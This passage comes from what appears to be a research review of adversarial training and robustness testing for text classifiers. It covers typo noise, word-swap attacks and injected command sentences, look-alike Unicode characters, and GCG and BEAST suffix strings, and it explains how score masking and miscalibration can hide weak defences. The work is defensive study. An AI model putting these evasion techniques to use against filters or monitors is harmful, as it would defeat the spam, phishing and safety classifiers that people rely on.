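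Model size may also have contributed, since they report using BERT-small. But the undefended model's clean accuracies were within half a point of those Yoo and Qi report for BERT, so size probably made little difference.

Ivgi and Berant's results fall between those of the two studies. FreeLB raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 41.2% to 62.5%, slightly better than eight random synonym copies per text, and training took only 1.8 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. On BoolQ, the yes/no question task, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.8%, while the random copies reached 61.3%. Embedding noise therefore takes relatively little compute and is sometimes effective, but its protection depends heavily on the bound and the task.

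### Synthetic typos and real ones

Machine translation research gives a clearer test of whether training on broad noise protects against unknown changes, because human spelling mistakes are noise that no researcher designed. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained models to translate into English from texts with several kinds of error. They swapped adjacent letters, scrambled the letters of whole words, or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected natural errors from corrected Wikipedia pages and language learners' writing, and replaced every word that had a known misspelling with one.

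The table gives their results for German as BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Noise in training | Clean text | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
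| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

The results for scrambled words support the third premise. A model trained on swapped letters failed on scrambled words, but a model trained on fully scrambled words could also handle swapped letters, so the broader noise covered the narrower kind.

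Training on scrambled words, however, gave no protection against keyboard typos, and none of the artificial kinds of noise helped with natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German and found that 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Their artificial noise produced neither directly. Only training on natural errors helped with those, but the training and test errors came from the same table, so the model had already seen some of the test misspellings, much like a defender who has the attacker's synonym list.

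Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different mixture. They left 60% of the words alone and gave each of the others a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, with fresh noise in every epoch. Their models never trained on natural errors. When they misspelled every German test word that had a known misspelling, 39% of the total, the training noise raised the translation score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss from the errors. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech, and changed the scores on clean text by less than one point.

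Deletions were the most important part of the mixture. Without them, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, whereas leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Belinkov and Bisk had used swaps and substitutions but no deletions, although missing letters made up about a third of their sample of natural errors. The two papers' results are therefore compatible. Artificial noise helped when it included the kinds of mistakes people make, even though it contained none of their actual misspellings.

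The benefit also depends on how common the errors are. When natural errors affected only 2.4% of the German words, the training noise raised the score by 0.2 points. On Reddit posts, it made no clear difference, raising the score by 0.5 points in one translation direction and lowering it by 0.5 in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues note that such posts contain few misspellings and many new words, slang terms and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique". Random changes to single letters rarely produce such words.

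For the fourth premise, this means that a region defined by one kind of change protects poorly against changes outside it. Studies of classifiers suggest the same. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes the protection as "class-bounded". *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that training on one type of inserted sentence protected almost as well against other types of inserted sentence, while training on character noise did little even against character noise.

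### Imitating human attackers

People who attack a classifier by hand may go beyond synonyms and typos, rewriting most of a text and learning from each other's successes. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, asked which training data would prepare a classifier for such people. They used ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds. In each round, crowd workers wrote statements to make a model misjudge whether each statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers trained a stronger model for the workers to attack in each new round.

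Sinha and colleagues trained BERT's large version on ordinary data and on the first round of human attacks, then added artificial examples and tested it on the later rounds. One method, direct imitation, fine-tuned the language model T5 to write new statements in the style of the first-round attacks, given a passage and a label. A second method, steered imitation, also used a small classifier to push each new word towards the intended label. For comparison, they made copies of the first-round examples with TextFooler and BERT-Attack. These are the accuracies:

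| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler copies | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack copies | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| Steered imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |

Training on copies made by word substitution lowered accuracy on the second round, and training on TextFooler copies lowered accuracy on the first round by 20 points. Copies that imitated human attacks raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Copies that imitated ordinary examples helped much less, so the gain came largely from resembling the attacks. With three labels, guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The undefended classifier did no better than that on the later rounds, and the best classifier did about ten points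 better.

These results weaken the general case for training on noise unlike the attack. The useful noise resembled the way people construct the attack, not the particular words they use. A defender who has a record of real attacks can learn more from it than from a published attack algorithm.

Sinha and colleagues also checked whether the usual measures of an attack's quality would have identified the best training data. They judged 100 examples from each generator by hand and found that the labels were correct for 51% of the TextFooler copies, 39% of the direct imitations and 78% of the steered ones. Among correctly labelled examples, TextFooler fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, compared with 76% and 78% for the two kinds of imitation. TextFooler's copies were also more similar to the second-round attacks than the direct imitations were, according to a standard measure of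 similarity between collections of text. TextFooler beat direct imitation on all three measures, but its copies were much less useful for defence.

Results from only three generators are enough to show that the measures can be misleading, but not that they are worthless. Steered imitation had the most correct labels and gave the best result on the second round. A defender choosing between kinds of noise should compare the trained classifiers on real attacks kept out of training.

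Imitation also needs a supply of real attacks. With direct imitation, accuracy on the second round rose above the original 32.5% only when the generator had about 1,000 human examples. With 500, it was 30.8%. On a hate speech task, steered imitation improved scores on later rounds by about 0.02, which is within the margin of error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The later attacks were also written against other models, so nobody had tried to fool the newly trained classifiers.

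## How far protection carries over to other kinds of attack

Imitating human attackers helped Sinha and colleagues' classifier because the later attackers used much the same methods. But attackers can switch methods, so a defender needs to know how much training against one kind of attack helps against another. To measure this, researchers group attacks into families by how they change the text, such as with typos, synonyms, look-alike characters or inserted sentences. They train on some families and test on attacks held out of training.

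The results are easy to misread. Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 96%, and training on other attacks raises it to 97.5%. That looks excellent, but the attack did little damage in the first place. A fairer measure uses three accuracies under the held-out attack: u for an undefended classifier, h for one trained on other attacks, and f for one trained on the held-out attack as well. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

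$$\frac{h-u}{f-u}$$

If f is 98.5% in this example, the share is 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

### Altered characters in spam messages

A September 2026 study of text-message spam, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, reports all three accuracies for BERT. The researchers made altered copies of 10% of the spam in their training set, or about 2,100 messages. One classifier trained on copies from all nine of their attacks. Another trained on copies from only two attacks, which insert a random letter into a word or insert characters that do not show on the screen. The table gives the share of altered spam that each classifier caught for the seven attacks that the latter never saw:

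| Held-out attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two other attacks | Trained on all nine | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 94% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Digits or symbols that resemble letters | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | Over 100% |
| Word replaced | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | Over 100% |
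| Display order reversed | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 66% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 66% |

The researchers consider the attacks in the first five rows related to the two used in training. On these, training on two attacks came within 2.3 points of full training, but on look-alike letters it fell 19.8 points short.

The results in the last column are less consistent. Undefended BERT already caught 94% to 97% of spam with related edits, so there was little to gain, and each percentage depends on a few messages. Only look-alike letters seriously weakened BERT, and training on the two other attacks achieved two thirds of the possible gain, a larger share than for spaces inside words. Protection carried over to a different family of attack, but one altered message in five still got past the filter, compared with one in 200 after full training.

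The paper attributes the remaining gap to how look-alike letters change the classifier's input. Deleting or inserting a letter leaves a misspelt word in the same alphabet, while a look-alike letter comes from another alphabet. A reader sees no difference, but the classifier receives word pieces that rarely appeared in that position in its training data.

Some of the protection may come from the classifier learning that broken words and strange characters mean spam, since all the altered copies were spam. This would help against every attack in the table, because the altered test messages were all spam too. But it would also lead the classifier to flag legitimate messages that mix alphabets. Full adversarial training raised the share of legitimate messages that BERT flagged only from 0.30% to 0.82%, but those messages had not been altered.

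The study reports 300 attacked messages, but its percentages for undefended BERT fit 392. It gives the source of the copies used for full training as the training set in one place and the test set in another. If the fully trained classifier saw copies of test messages, its 99.5% is too high and the gap on look-alike letters is smaller than it seems. Messages with a reversed display order did not survive delivery to a real phone, so that row is useful only for testing whether protection carries over to other attacks.

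### Inserted sentences, with a control

Adding altered copies to a training set also makes the set larger, and extra training alone can change a classifier. *Antares-Smaug*, from November 2026, uses a control to account for this. The researchers worked with Laya, an open text classifier that receives a text, a question and a list of named options as labels, and gives each option a probability.

They fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 ordinary rows of data plus 761 extra rows. For the control, the extra rows were unchanged copies of existing ones. For five other models, the same rows carried attacks from one of four families, or from all four in turn:

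- **Commands** tell the model to choose a particular option.
- **Option names** put the name of an option into the text without a command.
- **Character noise** includes typos, capitals, look-alike letters and invisible characters.
- **Neutral filler** is boilerplate that has nothing to do with the question.

The seed and the rest of the training setup stayed the same, so differences from the control should come from the attacks, apart from some training noise.

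The held-out attacks included commands in new wordings, imitations of chat messages and claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer. The researchers also held out new Unicode edits, new filler, disguised commands, and long passages full of option names. An inserted sentence succeeds when the model picks the option that the attacker wants. A character edit or filler succeeds when the model loses a correct answer. The table gives the control's attack success rate and the change in percentage points after each kind of training:

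| Held-out attacks | Control | Commands | Option names | Character noise | Neutral filler | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inserted sentences | 34.3% | −30.0 | −29.1 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Disguised commands and passages full of option names | 16.5% | −9.6 | −11.1 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| New Unicode edits | 34.7% | −2.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| New neutral filler | 17.0% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |

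The control's attack success rate differs slightly between comparisons because each one counts only the items that both models got right before the attack. Against the model trained on all four families, new inserted sentences succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for its control. The success rate for Unicode edits and filler combined fell much less, from 25.4% to 20.2%. Most of that fall came from the filler, since the rate for Unicode edits alone fell by only three points.

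Training on commands cut the success rate of new inserted sentences by 30 points and that of the commands used in training by 22, though the commands had started from a lower rate. This contradicted a prediction the researchers had written down before the experiments, that training on a single family would help against that family and little else.

Other tests in the paper suggest that the attack sentences work mainly by naming an option. Laya as released picked the attacker's option on 40.4% of items when the text casually mentioned its name, and on 31.9% even when a sentence denied that it was correct. The rate was 5.2% with a command that named no option and 1.9% with an unrelated word. The released model behaved as if it were matching words in the text against the names of its options, which would explain why training on bare names protected about as well as training on commands. Both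 could teach the model that a stray mention of an option is poor evidence for choosing it.

Training on neutral filler reduced the effect of the new inserted sentences by 15.8 points, about half as much as training on commands did. This is harder to explain, because filler contains neither a command nor an option name. Filler and injected sentences both sit next to the real text without being part of it, so the model may have learned to give less weight to material irrelevant to the question. If so, perhaps half of the protection against commands comes from this and the rest from learning about option names. The researchers did not test this, and the two effects need not add up.

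The control matters when judging the size of these effects. In a comparison without one, an ordinary fine-tune of Laya cut the success rate of newly worded commands from 59.3% to 36.3%. Of its 2,818 training rows, 109 contained a planted instruction, but the others were also new to the model, so the comparison cannot show which rows helped.

One limit of these results is that a language model wrote all 566 test items and their labels. The researchers also used only one underlying model and one training run for each kind of attack. Repeating the ordinary fine-tune with a different seed changed the results by 1.1 points on average, so a difference of two or three points in the table means little, but a difference of 30 is reliable. The same people wrote both the training attacks and the held-out ones, mostly with about five wordings per family, so an outsider's attacks might differ more from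 the training attacks than the held-out ones do. Each attack was a fixed string, and an attacker who can try many strings on each text does much better.

### Why character edits resist training

Training on character noise lowered the success rate of that noise by only 5.8 points, and of new Unicode edits by 3.7. *Antares-Smaug* relates the damage from such edits to the number of tokens they add. The ordinary fine-tuned model lost 72% of its correct answers when an invisible space was put after every character, and 71% when all the letters were replaced with full-width versions. It lost 2.6% when a control character reversed the display order, which leaves the tokens almost unchanged. Across 16 such edits, the rank correlation between the growth in tokens and the loss of correct answers was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

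This suggests why there is so little protection to carry over. A sentence attack leaves the original text intact, so the model only has to ignore the added text. A character edit replaces familiar word pieces with a long run of fragments, and the model has to recover the words from them. Different edits produce different fragments, so training on one kind may help little with another. Laya also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so an edit that increases the token count may push part of a text past that limit, and training cannot recover words that the model does not receive.

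The spam study found much better carry-over between character edits, and the labels may account for part of the difference. Only spam contained the edits in that study, so strange characters were a sign of the correct label. In the Laya experiment, the altered rows kept whatever labels they had, so the classifier couldn't use strange characters to predict the label. A defender who alters copies of only one class may therefore be measuring how well the classifier detects tampering, which is useful in a spam filter but misleading as a test of whether the classifier can read damaged text.

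Cleaning the text before classification worked better against these edits. The researchers wrote a program that converts Unicode variants to standard characters and removes invisible characters and sentences that look like commands. It cut the success rate of the new Unicode edits against the ordinary fine-tune from 34.9% to 1.5%. The researchers knew the list of held-out families when they wrote the program, so the drop is closer to a best case than to a fair test.

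They also wrote a cleaning program from the four training families alone and froze its code before they saw any held-out result. It lowered the rate for Unicode edits only to 23.7%, and the rate for new inserted sentences from 36.8% to 27.0%. Fine-tuning on the same four families had brought the rate for new sentences close to zero, so rules written for known sentences carried over to new ones much less than training did. Rules for characters can cover whole groups of Unicode symbols in advance, if the author thinks of them.

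The two defences also work together. After fine-tuning on all four families, character edits and filler had an average success rate of 16.0%, and adding the broader cleaning program lowered it to 9.1%. Clean accuracy was 86.9% with or without the program.

### Meaningless strings and where they appear

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tests attacks that search differently but produce similar-looking text. The attacks target classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, including ones that detect spam email and ones that judge which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. Each attack adds a short string of mostly meaningless tokens to the end of the text. The simplest tries random tokens until the classifier errs. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a relative of HotFlip, improves the string step by step. BEAST builds the string one token at a time and keeps the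 seven best candidates, without using gradients.

They trained the classifiers in rounds. Each round attacks 200 texts with the current model as the target and adds the results to a pool. The classifier then trains on 1,000 examples, a mixture of clean texts and attacked ones from the pool, with recent and difficult ones more likely to appear. The attack also gets stronger in later rounds. On several tasks, training on GCG cut its success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The table gives the results for carry-over:

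| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens at the end | GCG string at the end | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained less |
| GCG string at the end | BEAST string at the end | Models of all sizes gained strong protection |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string near the end, 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or levelled off |
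| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Training on random tokens would be a convenient defence because it needs no gradients. By a rough comparison of the figures above, it gave small models a little over a fifth of the gain that training on GCG eventually gave them. The researchers suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so seeing many odd endings is enough to help them, while large models need harder examples.

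The amount of training may also have played a part. To use similar computing power for each size, the researchers trained the smallest models for up to 250 rounds on random tokens and the largest for only five. Large models learned more from each round in the other experiments, but that may not have made up for the fiftyfold difference in rounds.

The strong protection against BEAST fits the pattern in the Laya results. BEAST and GCG search in different ways, but both add a strange ending to an otherwise normal text. BEAST was also the weaker attack here, so it was an easier test.

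The position of the string mattered more than the method that found it. In these classifiers, a token can influence only what comes after it. A string at the end leaves the model's representation of the real text unchanged, so the classifier can learn to discount the last few tokens. A string at the start can affect the representation of every later word. This may be why training on strings at the end did not protect against strings at the start, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They treat strings at the start as further from the training data. They also tested these strings with only one training run per model, because this attack takes much more computation.

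Some of the tasks were hard even without an attack. The classifiers that compared chatbot conversations for harm were about 59% to 71% accurate on clean text, where guessing would give 50%. Their results are weaker evidence about a dependable filter than the results for spam, where even the smallest model reached 98%.

### Word swaps and inserted text

Inserted text and word swaps are perhaps the two kinds of attack a defender is most likely to face together. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin trained models against each kind and tested them on both. Their models give a text a score instead of a label. Retrievers and rerankers score how well a passage answers a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training.

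Scores allow a simple rule for adversarial training, which is that an altered copy should never score higher than its original. Tamber and colleagues add a penalty whenever it does:

$$\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s(x) is the original's score and s(x′) is the copy's. If the original scores 2.0 and the copy 2.6, the penalty is 0.36. If the copy scores 1.5, there is no penalty. They apply this rule to copies with random typos and word edits, copies with one round of HotFlip swaps, and copies with an unrelated sentence inserted. When the inserted text is the search query, they use a slightly different rule, under which an irrelevant passage must not outscore a relevant one. They also train some models with PGD.

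To test against word swaps, they let a gradient-guided attack make up to 512 edits to an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer until it outscored the good ones. The table gives the average number of edits, counting 512 for a failed attack, so higher is better. For inserted sentences it gives the attack success rate, so lower is better:

| Training | Reranker, edits needed | Reranker, inserted sentences | Reward model, edits needed | Reward model, inserted sentences |
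|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 62 | 21.1% | 94 | 2.33% |
| Random typos and word edits | 106 | 23.0% | 176 | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 258 | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise (PGD) | 76 | 20.1% | 123 | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.20% | 142 | 0.03% |
| All except paraphrases | 151 | 0.32% | 272 | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip swaps nearly tripled the number of edits an attacker needed, but it did almost nothing against inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues call this a blind spot because the two kinds of training that use gradients are among the most common for language models. Training on inserted text almost eliminated successful insertions. It also made the reward model harder to attack with swaps, but the reranker slightly easier.

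Protection carried over more consistently between different kinds of edit. Training on random typos and word edits, which use no gradient, raised the number of gradient-guided swaps an attack needed from 62 to 106 for the reranker and from 94 to 176 for the reward model. It also gave some protection against swaps suggested by a masked language model. All of these attacks make small changes at scattered points in the text, unlike inserting a sentence.

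Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded against the reranker 88.3% of the time after HotFlip training, because a limit of 512 edits gives an attacker a lot of freedom. Tamber and colleagues set the limit that high to see differences that a smaller one would hide. Their test for inserted sentences is also strict because it counts any rise in the score of a relevant passage or preferred answer as a success for the attack, however small. The 21.1% figure is therefore not the rate at which a search engine would return the wrong result. For most of the robustness tests, they trained only one underlying model in each role, and none of the models were ordinary classifiers.

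*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in existing models, without an adversarial training experiment. The study attacked 30 models that choose among options or give scores, including close relatives of Laya. Among the 24 that played no part in selecting the attacks, the model least affected by text edits gave a wrong answer on 11.4% of the edited texts, but chose the attacker's option on 55.3% of the texts with an injected instruction. The study favoured attacks that fooled several other models, so both rates are probably higher than for attacks picked at random, but this selection would not explain the gap between them.

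### Training on several families at once

Defenders can train on one example of every attack family they can think of. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, training on a mix of methods always came close to the best single method and usually protected against a wider range of attacks. Each text gets one randomly chosen kind of alteration, so the mix does not need a full set of copies from every attack.

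The Laya results are similar. Dividing the 761 extra rows among four families protected about as well against new sentences as using all of them for commands, and about as well against new filler as using all of them for filler. Clean accuracy was 1.9 points below the control's, although the margin of error for the difference includes zero. The mixture did no better against Unicode edits than training on character noise alone, so variety gave the model each family's benefit but no broader resistance.

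*destroR* reports a similar benefit for classifiers of Bangla sentiment. The researchers compared training on paraphrases, on back-translations, and on all their attack families together, then tested the classifiers again with five attacks, including TextFooler and BAE. The combined training lowered the success rate of every attack. However, the combined training data included attacks similar to each of those five, so the result is evidence that training on many kinds of attack works, but it doesn't show that the protection carries over to kinds missing from the training data.

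A defender can also combine classifiers instead of attacks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tests a group made up of the BERT trained on two attacks, an LSTM, and fastText, a simple and fast classifier based on word vectors. The three split text into tokens differently, so an edit that fools one may not fool the others. Even without adversarial training, the LSTM caught 72.4% of spam with look-alike letters, far more than undefended BERT. When the group flagged a message as spam if any of the three did, it caught 88.6% of these messages, compared with 79.7% for the adversarially trained BERT alone.

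However, a false alarm from any member becomes a false alarm for the whole group. The group flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, while the BERT trained on all nine attacks flagged 0.82% and caught 99.5% of the look-alike spam. When the defender can identify an attack family in advance, adding it to the training data catches more spam and raises fewer false alarms. The group is more useful against attack families the defender did not anticipate.

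## Testing the trained classifier

After training, the defender needs to know how well the classifier will perform against attackers who adapt to it. Most testing mistakes make a weak defence look strong, and following six steps in order prevents the most common ones.

### Fix the attacker's limits

A defender should set the rules of the attack before running it, because the rules can change the score more than the defence does. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. Each substitute now needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, the whole text needed a similarity of 0.98, and a grammar checker rejected new errors. They picked the two thresholds by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning. The table gives the attack success rate against undefended BERT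 classifiers:

| Limits | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All the strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Strict, without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Strict, without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

On IMDB, dropping the word limit alone raised the success rate by 73 points. The search method mattered far less. On MR, replacing TextFooler's search with one that evolves a population of texts raised the rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under loose limits and from 10.6% to 12.0% under strict ones. Comparing two papers that use different limits therefore can't show which defence is better, even if both ran TextFooler.

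How strictly a test should limit changes to the text depends on how much alteration the attacker's readers will accept. A phishing message has to read like a bank's, so a test of a phishing classifier should have strict limits. Morris and colleagues mention people who share PDFs illegally, whose readers know the text has been altered and don't care as long as they can follow it, so a classifier that looks for such files needs a test with loose limits.

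In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues set two limits on attacks by loosening each until further loosening hardly lowered accuracy. These limits allow 50 substitutes per word and changes to 30% of the words in news articles or 10% in film reviews. The team capped queries at 50 times the number of words, about 10,400 for an average IMDB review, because a greedy attack tries each substitute for each word at most once. The benchmark leaves out searches that evolve a population of texts, which did poorly under this cap in early trials.

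A cap on queries can also exaggerate the benefit of training. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retrieval model with a smaller and a larger search, before and after training it on typos and word edits. Training seemed to help much more against the smaller search, which kept 8 partly altered texts, tried 8 variants of each and ran for up to 128 steps, or about 8,200 candidates. The larger search kept 16 texts, tried 16 variants of each and ran for 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates.

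Ivgi and Berant tested attacks with 2,000 queries per text, then with more. TextFooler and random search stopped improving, but the best-first and genetic searches kept fooling the classifiers more often, especially on long reviews. Because the ranking of the attacks did not change, Ivgi and Berant consider 2,000 queries enough for comparing methods. That budget may be too small for estimating how often an attacker who makes more queries will succeed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* recommends measuring robustness as attacker and defender both use more computation, and a defender can do this on a small scale by testing at two or three query budgets.

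### Attack the retrained model afresh

It is tempting to save the adversarial examples that fooled the old classifier and run the new one on them. Si and colleagues tested this shortcut on classifiers that had no defence at all. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned each model again on the same data with a different random seed, and measured accuracy on the saved TextFooler texts and under a new TextFooler attack:

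| Classifier | SST2, saved texts | SST2, new attack | IMDB, saved texts | IMDB, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, the original target | 5.66% | 5.66% | 3.48% | 3.48% |
| BERT, second seed | 45.36% | 3.46% | 76.64% | 1.64% |
| BERT, third seed | 45.80% | 2.97% | 76.23% | 2.46% |
| RoBERTa, the original target | 3.29% | 3.29% | 1.84% | 1.84% |
| RoBERTa, second seed | 41.63% | 5.82% | 77.46% | 3.48% |
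| RoBERTa, third seed | 40.91% | 9.34% | 76.64% | 2.87% |

Retraining with a different seed appears to raise accuracy on saved adversarial texts by about 40 points on SST2 and more than 70 on IMDB, but the new classifiers are as easy to attack as the old ones. The apparent gain probably occurs because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves most of its texts just across the decision boundary. Any retraining moves the boundary a little, which puts many of the saved texts back on the correct side.

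Under the new attacks, RoBERTa's accuracy on SST2 with no defence ranged from 3.29% to 9.34% across three seeds, so a gain of five or six points from one run may be due to chance. Morris and colleagues averaged over five seeds when they added adversarial examples to the MR training set, either 7,382 from TextFooler or 825 from their strict version. They ran new attacks on 1,000 test reviews and found no significant change in robustness from either set. This contradicts the result of Jin and colleagues, who measured a gain of about seven points on the same dataset. Morris and colleagues offer only hypotheses to explain the difference.

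### Hold out whole families and train a control

The defender should keep whole families of attacks out of training for use in testing, not just some wordings from each family. Training on commands did little to protect Laya against Unicode edits, which a test with only new wordings of commands would not have shown.

Without a control, the defender may credit the attacks with gains that came from extra training. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (2024) fine-tuned BERT on small training sets with no augmentation, but trained for longer and softened the labels slightly. Accuracy on one version of SST2 was 60.6%, up from the 52.9% reported in earlier work. Across datasets, the gains were between 2% and 10%, larger than those earlier studies had reported for augmentation. These gains were on clean text, not under attack.

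In *Antares-Smaug*, Laya trained on all four attack families was about two points less accurate on clean text than the control, but only 0.2 points less accurate than the ordinary fine-tune, which had no extra rows. Without the control, the researchers would have seen almost none of this possible loss of accuracy.

Before running the experiments, those researchers also wrote down their predictions and the result that would refute each one. Of the 16 predictions they eventually scored, six failed and five held only in part. Anyone who chooses the tests after seeing the results can easily avoid finding such failures.

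### Allow several attempts

An average over fixed attack strings assumes that the attacker picks one string at random and gives up if it fails. *Antares-Smaug* also measured what happens when the attacker can try several of 34 held-out strings on each text and keep the best:

| Model | One string, on average | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 39.6% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
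| Ordinary fine-tune | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tune, with the cleaning program written from the training families | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Trained on all four families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on all four families, with the broader cleaning program | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

Training on attacks cut the attack success rate by 77% for a single string and by 33% for the best of 34 strings, compared with the ordinary fine-tune. The cleaning program's benefit fell from 22% to 3%.

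An attacker can achieve these rates without seeing the model's scores. A text counts as a success if at least one string works, so sending all 34 versions does just as well. Sending them all is realistic for spam, where another message costs almost nothing, but less so for a job application.

If each string had an independent 5.3% chance of success on every text, at least one of 34 tries would succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.947³⁴). The actual figure was 57.9%, so the successes cluster on the same texts, and 42% of texts withstood all 34 strings. A defender could look at what the vulnerable texts have in common.

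The 57.9% figure is too high for an attacker who controls only the text, because some of the 34 strings edit an option's description or add a decoy option. It is probably too low for an attacker who optimises a string against the model's weights, which the researchers did not try.

### Check whether the defence only hides its scores

TextFooler and similar attacks rely on small changes in the classifier's scores. If those changes disappear, the attacks fail even though texts that would fool the classifier still exist. Some defences appear strong mostly for this reason.

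The benchmark by Li and colleagues has a clear example in SAFER, which can either average the label scores of its randomly altered versions or count their votes and report the vote shares as probabilities. The trained model is the same either way. The table gives accuracy on AG News under TextFooler:

| Defence | Scores averaged | Votes counted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
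| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

If an attacker's swap lowers the average probability of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.90 but all 100 versions still favour that label, the vote stays at 100 to 0, so the attacker sees no progress and abandons the word. Hiding 90% of the words makes the versions disagree more often, so the votes reveal more to the attacker and the gain from counting them is smaller. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers average the scores when testing a new defence.

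A real service can count votes or return only the label, which makes attacks harder, but testing it then requires an attack designed for that setting. *TextHacker* (2022) presents one that uses only the predicted label. With at most 2,000 queries per IMDB review, it and two similar attacks fooled BERT far more often than two population-based attacks did. The target was an ordinary BERT, so the experiment does not give a success rate against voting defences, but it shows that hiding scores does not stop an attacker.

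Overconfidence can also hide the scores, sometimes by accident. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced it deliberately by dividing a classifier's label scores by a small number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In the invented review from the first section, deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.71, so the gap between the two label scores falls from 3.48 to 0.90. At a temperature of 0.01, the gaps become 348 and 90, and a computer stores both probabilities as exactly 1. "Superb" now looks no more important than "film", although the classifier still gives every text the same label.

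On a DeBERTa film-review classifier, this kind of rescaling raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%. Raina and colleagues undid the effect in three steps:

1. On a set of labelled clean texts, find the temperature that makes the probabilities fit the labels best.
2. Run the attack against the classifier with its scores rescaled by that temperature.
3. Test the resulting texts on the original, unscaled classifier.

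Accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.82%. The same problem arose when gradients were normalised during training, a step in one of the adversarial training methods tested. With this step, PGD appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 58.02%, but after recalibration accuracy was 17.73%, no better than with no defence. PGD without this step scored 19.92%.

Adversarial data augmentation still gave a modest gain after both classifiers were recalibrated. A classifier trained on copies perturbed by DeepWordBug, a typo attack, scored 37.43% under that attack, compared with 21.11% for the undefended classifier. Under TextFooler, they scored 22.36% and 18.79%. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibration in every robustness test. It takes little computation but can miss underconfident classifiers, so for those they search for the temperature at which the attack works best.

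Randomness at prediction time can also mislead an attack. Moon and colleagues found that the attack became effective again when they averaged predictions over many masked versions of the input. The defender should therefore average several runs of a randomised classifier at each query before trusting its accuracy under attack.

### Price the false alarms

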